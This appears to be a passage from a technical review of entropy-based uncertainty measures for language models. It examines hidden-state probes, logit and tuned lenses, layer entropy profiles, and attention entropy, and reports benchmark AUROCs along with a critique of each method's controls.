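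| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The probes lead only on misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about as well as a simple classifier on the hidden states.

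Several controls make it unlikely that the probes relied on superficial features. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.54, and a probe still reached 0.93 on paraphrased answers to new questions. The direction the probe found also influences what the model writes. When Cho and colleagues shifted the hidden states of Qwen2-7B-Instruct in this direction while the model generated its own answers, the error rate fell from 56 to 52 per cent. Shifting them the opposite way raised it to 61 per cent, and random directions had almost no effect.

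The comparison with semantic entropy is less fair than it looks in the table. Semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's own answers to a question, so it gives the same score to the right and wrong answers supplied for that question, whereas a probe can use the supplied answer to distinguish them. Cho and colleagues leave testing whether their probes detect errors in freely written answers to future work.

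It is also unclear what the probes detect. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.39 to 0.66 on other question sets. Training on several sets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. The probes trained only on TruthfulQA may have learned to recognize popular myths, which would work well on that set and badly on others.

### Certain of a falsehood, or trained out of doubt

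An aligned model that repeats a wrong answer may be certain of it. If its training text stated a myth thousands of times, a semantic entropy of zero correctly measures the model's uncertainty, and the mistake is to treat certainty as truth. Alternatively, the base model may have spread its probability over several answers, and post-training may have moved it onto one. In that case, the entropy is a misleading measure of the model's evidence.

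Sampling the base model should distinguish the two cases. Its answers would already repeat a myth learned before post-training, but they would still vary on a question where post-training had hidden the model's uncertainty.

On average, the evidence supports the view that these models have hidden doubt. Agreement between samples matches accuracy in base models and often exceeds it after post-training. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the probabilities of both wrong and right answers, and a reward for entropy limited this effect. The aligned version of Qwen3-14B also gave samples that formed a single cluster more often than the base version did. This supports the same view, but the clusters were based on overlap in wording, and nobody has checked whether the base model's varied answers included the correct ones.

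These averages do not explain any particular error. A calibrated base model still makes some confident mistakes, and Simhi and colleagues found confident errors in base models, where post-training cannot be the cause. TruthfulQA is the least suitable benchmark for finding hidden uncertainty because its questions target falsehoods that are common in text, many of which a base model could have learned firmly.

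Neither explanation fully fits the probe results. A hidden state that distinguishes a myth from the truth shows that the model has information its answer does not use, but this does not necessarily mean the model is uncertain. A novelist who knows that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon can write a character who believes it is, without hesitating over the words. If a model repeats a myth because such text usually continues that way, its low entropy accurately reflects how predictable the text is, but does not reflect the model's information that the claim is false. Sampling more answers or clustering them better would not reveal that information.

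## Entropy in middle layers and attention weights

A model's hidden states can contain information that its answer does not reflect, so researchers also compute entropy inside the model, mainly from the middle layers and the attention weights. Neither directly gives a distribution over answers.

### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes the two steps that normally follow the last layer, the final normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$, and applies them to an earlier one:

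$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's real output distribution, so the entropy is the ordinary token entropy.

At earlier layers, the distribution is not necessarily a prediction of the next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies the lens to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. For the layer 20 hidden state at the word "Tower", the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, though neither is likely to follow "The Eiffel Tower". Copying this hidden state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's prediction from Rome to Paris, so later layers used information about Paris even though the lens had ranked "France" higher. The entropy of such a distribution measures how many words the hidden state resembles,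 which may have little to do with how unsure the model is about the next word.

Training fits the output step to the last layer and doesn't require it to work on middle layers. High entropy in a middle layer may therefore mean only that the output step failed to decode that layer.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the output step uses only the second. If the second entry is 5, "Paris" gets a logit of 5 and "Lyon" a logit of −5. If it is zero, both get a logit of zero. In a middle layer the state is (5, 0), and the 5 already represents Paris. The lens gives each city a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. A later layer copies the first entry into the second, and the entropy falls almost to zero. Both layers contain the same information about the answer, but the output step can use it only in the later one.

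Entropy can also be low because the lens fails to decode a layer correctly. In some Llama models, lens entropy is low in the first layers, high in the middle and low again at the end. The model has used little of the context by the first layers, so low entropy there is unlikely to mean that it has already determined the next word.

### Correcting each layer with the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023. It learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer and applies them before the output step:

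$$p^{(\ell)}_{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, but not the model itself, to bring the layer's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. In the example with two entries, the tuned lens could learn to copy the first entry into the second, which would bring the middle layer's entropy close to zero.

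Comparing the two lenses on the same layer and text can therefore reveal a failed reading:

| Logit-lens entropy | Tuned-lens entropy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer already determines much of the prediction, but the output step can't read it |
| Low | High | The logit lens gives a misleadingly sharp reading |
| Low | Low | The layer already determines much of the prediction |
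| High | High | The prediction is still open, or the layer holds it in a form that the correction can't recover |

The last row is ambiguous because the correction is linear. If the answer were Paris when two entries had the same sign and Lyon when they had opposite signs, no linear correction could separate the two cases. Even a reliable tuned-lens reading shows only how far a layer determines the model's final prediction, which may be wrong.

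Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used both lenses to predict whether a model's answer was correct. At every layer and token position, they recorded the entropy of the lens distribution and three other features based on the token the model chose: its rank, its negative log-probability, and whether it was among the most probable tokens. They gave all these features to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Trained tuned lenses were publicly available for three of their six models. These are the AUROCs:

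| Model | TriviaQA, logit lens | TriviaQA, tuned lens | MMLU, logit lens | MMLU, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.760 |

The tuned lens did slightly worse every time. Both lenses usually did much better than asking these models for a confidence score, which gave AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.59, except for one of 0.783. Across all six models, which also included Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, the logit lens had AUROCs from 0.711 to 0.939.

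These AUROCs can't establish that the logit lens needs no correction. A decision tree splits each feature at a threshold, so only the order of the values matters. Suppose the logit lens gave entropies between 6 and 8 nats at some layer and the tuned lens gave 2 to 4 nats, with the examples in the same order. A random forest would predict equally well from either, although the two lenses would give different estimates of the model's uncertainty. Entropy was also only one of four kinds of feature. A more direct test would compare the two entropies at each layer and then check how well each predicts errors by itself.

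Liu and colleagues also found that features from all the layers before the last predicted correctness better than features from the last layer alone. But the earlier features came from dozens of layers instead of one, so the result doesn't show that any particular middle layer is more informative than the last. On TriviaQA, the two most important features were the entropy and the negative log-probability at the last layer, where the lens needs no correction.

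### Entropy profiles across layers

*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) computes the logit-lens entropy after every layer and calls the resulting list an entropy profile. Each token generated by a 32-layer model has a profile of 32 numbers. The paper interprets a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as a widening of the set of candidate tokens, and a fall as a narrowing.

To check this interpretation, they defined the candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 60 per cent of the probability. Ten equally likely tokens, for example, would give six candidates, and 20 would give 12. Across layers of four Llama and Gemma models, changes in entropy had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the number of candidates. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates.

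These results show that entropy is a reasonable summary of the lens distribution's width. They don't show that the lens decodes the layer correctly, because the entropy and the number of candidates come from the same distribution.

The check across Rényi orders has the same limitation, because every order is computed from the same logit-lens probabilities and a misread layer would affect all of them. Ali and colleagues used entropy profiles to tell whether a model was writing a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log. For two small models, the AUROC was between 0.966 and 0.987 at orders 1/2, 1 and 5. Profiles stayed informative from about order 0.5 to order 20, so the result hardly depends on how much weight improbable tokens get.

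Even with a blank prompt, when there is no question to be uncertain about, the profiles of 12 models grouped by family (GPT, Gemma, Llama or Qwen). A simple classifier identified the family from these profiles with an F1 score of 0.98. In GPT models, entropy starts high and falls gradually, while in Llama models it starts low and has a long plateau. Much of a profile's shape therefore comes from how a family of models represents text.

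Within one model, profiles predict the kind of prompt much better than the correctness of the answer:

| What the profile predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Task: continue a story, count its words, or name its subject or main idea | 0.95–0.98 |
| Format: poem, scientific piece or chat log | 0.97–0.99 |
| Whether an MMLU answer is right | 0.67–0.74 |

The task experiment used 2,400 prompts, some with the story's words in random order, so the differences did not depend on normal word order. Counting words and continuing a story produce different kinds of output, and an entropy profile can reflect that difference without measuring the model's uncertainty about either task.

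The correctness result could have a similar cause. MMLU covers 57 subjects of varying difficulty, and all three prompt formats named the subject. A profile that revealed whether a question was about law or biology would predict errors to some extent even if it contained nothing about the model's uncertainty on that question. Testing the classifier within each subject would remove this shortcut. The paper's baseline guessed in proportion to how common right and wrong answers were, so the result also doesn't show whether the middle layers add anything to ordinary token entropy.

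Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) found in *What Intermediate Layers Know* that trends in middle-layer entropy separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones, but not from harmless prompts that resembled them. They do not claim that this entropy measures epistemic uncertainty.

For each MMLU question, Ali and colleagues also skipped the layers with the largest rises in entropy, the layers with the largest falls, or random layers. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping layers with large rises did more harm than skipping layers with large falls, but in the fourth it did less.

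This shows that some of these layers are essential, but not that they are essential because of their effect on entropy, since skipping a layer removes everything it does. The layers with the largest rises may also lie at particular depths, such as near the start of a Llama model, where removing a layer could disrupt all later processing. Random skipping doesn't control for depth, so a better control would skip other layers at similar depths.

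### Separate entropies for each part of a layer

Each layer adds two vectors to the hidden state, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward network, the block of neurons that follows them. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to both vectors and to the resulting hidden state. This gives three entropies per layer, or 96 for a model with 32 layers. A small neural network uses these entropies to predict whether an answer is right.

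The idea is that attention brings in information from the context, while the feed-forward network supplies what the model learned in training. All three entropies should fall across the layers if these two sources support the same answer, and some should stay high if they conflict.

Lens readings are harder to interpret for the two added vectors than for the hidden state. Yang and colleagues caution that the readings for these vectors are not themselves next-token predictions. Normalisation also rescales each vector to a standard size, so an attention output too small to affect the prediction can give the same low entropy as one that determines it.

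The tests used 10,000 examples from each of four question sets, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. These are the ranges of AUROC over the four sets:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.53–0.75 | 0.53–0.70 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.68–0.74 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.59–0.67 |
| LLM-Check (attention statistics) | 0.51–0.59 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.53–0.56 |
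| SAPLMA (hidden-state probe) | 0.74–0.83 | 0.70–0.83 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.61–0.77 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.66–0.73 |
| ICR Probe (changes to the hidden state) | 0.80–0.84 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.74–0.79 |
| TriLens | 0.91–0.94 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.89–0.94 |

TriLens came first in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set and beat ICR Probe by 0.12 on average. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA scored 0.830 and TriLens 0.810. In a control experiment with the same features and same kind of network, TriLens averaged 0.869, compared with 0.909 in the main results, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

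The lead over ordinary entropy does not come only from the middle layers. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual output distribution, so one can compare that layer's entropy by itself with the length-normalised baseline. For two models and two question sets, the last layer was also the best single layer:

| Model and questions | Length-normalised entropy | Last layer only | Hidden state, all layers | All three entropies, all layers |
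|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.593 | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.666 | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.943 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.694 | 0.720 | 0.763 | 0.810 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.888 | 0.924 |

The first two columns both use output entropy, so they probably differ because the methods read different tokens and combine them differently. For Llama on TriviaQA, that difference accounts for 0.24 of the total gain of 0.29. The earlier layers add 0.02, and the separate entropies for attention and the feed-forward network add 0.03. For Qwen on HotpotQA, the earlier layers add more, 0.13.

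The location of the best single layer also raises doubts. In six of the 12 combinations, it was one of the last two layers. For Gemma, which has 42 layers, it was the second layer on the HaluEval questions and the third on SQuAD2. Entropy that early in the model seems more likely to reflect features of the text than uncertainty about an answer.

The models processed finished answers from start to end, a procedure called teacher forcing. If a model didn't write the answer, its entropy may be high because the text is unfamiliar, even if it would have been confident when writing its own answer. Post-trained models have higher entropy on text they didn't write. Wrong answers may also differ from right ones in length or style, and none of the six baselines measures length alone.

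TriLens averaged an AUROC of 0.848 when trained on one question set and tested on another, compared with 0.738 for ICR Probe. The useful cues are therefore not specific to one set, but they could include differences in style between right and wrong answers that occur in several sets.

### Why attention entropy depends on context length

An attention head distributes a total weight of one over the positions it can see, which are the current token and those before it. If $a_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and there are $n$ visible positions, the attention entropy is

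$$H_{\text{att}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \ln a_j$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights over $n$ positions is at most $\ln n$, which is 2.3 nats for 10 positions and 6.9 nats for 1,000. A head that always spreads its attention evenly therefore has higher entropy later in a text, regardless of the model's uncertainty.

Attention sinks cause a different problem. In trained language models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, even when it is irrelevant to the question. The usual explanation is that softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. The first token is visible from every position, and the model can learn to make it contribute little.

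Suppose an attention head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 99 others, regardless of the prompt. Its entropy is 0.78 nats, which is low only because of the weight on the first token, since the head does not favor any of the others. Dropping the first token and rescaling the remaining weights raises the entropy to 4.60 nats, the maximum for 99 positions.

Researchers often divide attention entropy by $\ln n$ so that the maximum is always one. This corrects for length when attention is uniform, but it can introduce a new artifact for other patterns:

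| Attention pattern | Visible positions | Raw entropy (nats) | Divided by $\ln n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all positions | 10 | 2.30 | 1 |
| Even over all positions | 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 |
| Half on each of two positions | 10 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Half on each of two positions | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 on the first, the rest spread evenly | 100 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 on the first, the rest spread evenly | 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.15 |

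A head that always attends to two positions has the same raw entropy at any length, but its normalised entropy falls as the text gets longer. For the head with a sink, raw entropy rises with length while normalised entropy falls. Comparing attention entropy between questions is therefore safest when they have the same number of visible positions.

Attention entropy also depends on how researchers combine heads. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, both have zero entropy, but the average of their weights has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Entropy computed from averaged weights therefore reflects both diffuse attention within heads and differences between heads.

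### Attention entropy in reinforcement learning

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, used attention entropy to choose which tokens to train on. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. For each token in a response, they averaged the attention weights over all heads in layer 20, computed the entropy and divided it by $\ln n$. They then compared training on all tokens with training on selected groups. These are the average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks:

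| Tokens used for training | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| All | 34.4 |
| Random 20 per cent | 33.7 |
| 20 per cent with the highest token entropy | 34.4 |
| 20 per cent with the lowest attention entropy | 31.7 |
| 20 per cent with the highest attention entropy | 22.1 |

The last figure combines eight runs that trained on the tokens with the highest attention entropy. Five collapsed, producing very short responses or incoherent reasoning, and the other three averaged 35.8 per cent. Training on the first or last fifth of each response did not reproduce these results, so attention entropy was not just a substitute for token position.

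Attention entropy and token entropy had a correlation of −0.19 over 97,995 tokens. If both measured uncertainty about the next word, we would expect a clear positive correlation. Li and colleagues interpret attention entropy as a measure of how widely a token draws on its context. A model may draw on only one earlier line when choosing between two uncertain next steps, and on a whole argument when writing a predictable "therefore".

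They also examined raw entropy and two versions that limit the number of positions, one by keeping only the largest attention weights and the other by using only the first 256 visible positions. In every version, the high- and low-entropy groups stayed separate during training, and the low-entropy tokens concentrated their attention on fewer positions.

But how far back tokens attended depended on the version of entropy used. With normalised entropy, the low-entropy tokens could attend slightly farther back than the others. Normalisation may contribute to this, because dividing by $\ln n$ lowers the scores of some tokens late in a response, where there are distant positions to attend to.

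### Evidence about performance and knowledge

To test whether attention entropy can improve training, Li and colleagues kept all the tokens but weighted them by their entropy, emphasising low-entropy tokens at the start of training and high-entropy tokens later. Average accuracy rose from 34.4 per cent to between 37.2 and 37.4 per cent, depending on whether the entropy came from layer 8, 20 or 31.

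This is causal evidence that weighting tokens by attention entropy affects performance after training, but weaker evidence for the proposed order. The reverse schedule, with high-entropy tokens first, scored 36.9 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the original schedule at the same layer. The order mattered more on the difficult AIME problems, where the original schedule scored 9.8 per cent and the reverse scored 3.8 per cent. Testing random weights with the same spread and timing would help show how much of the improvement depends on attention entropy.

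The experiment changes how much each token counts in training but doesn't directly change how widely the model spreads its attention. A 2023 paper that Ali and colleagues cite connects attention entropy to performance more directly. In it, Zhai and colleagues link a collapse in attention entropy to unstable training and stabilise training by preventing the collapse. But training can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the model has learned a particular fact.

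An attention head's entropy can be close to zero both when it retrieves the relevant token and when it retrieves nothing useful, so low attention entropy doesn't necessarily mean certainty. An induction head working normally can concentrate its weight on the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. When Stolfo and colleagues made an induction head attend only to the first token, its attention entropy was zero, but it could no longer find the earlier copy of a repeated passage.

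None of these experiments changes what a model knows while keeping the text fixed, so they do not link attention entropy to knowledge. One could test for a link by teaching a model the meaning of "kichwa" and comparing its attention entropy on the same prompt before and after. Questions about Swahili words the model had not learned would show how much the training changed attention in general. Applying both lenses to the same questions would also show whether middle-layer entropy falls when the model learns the word's meaning.
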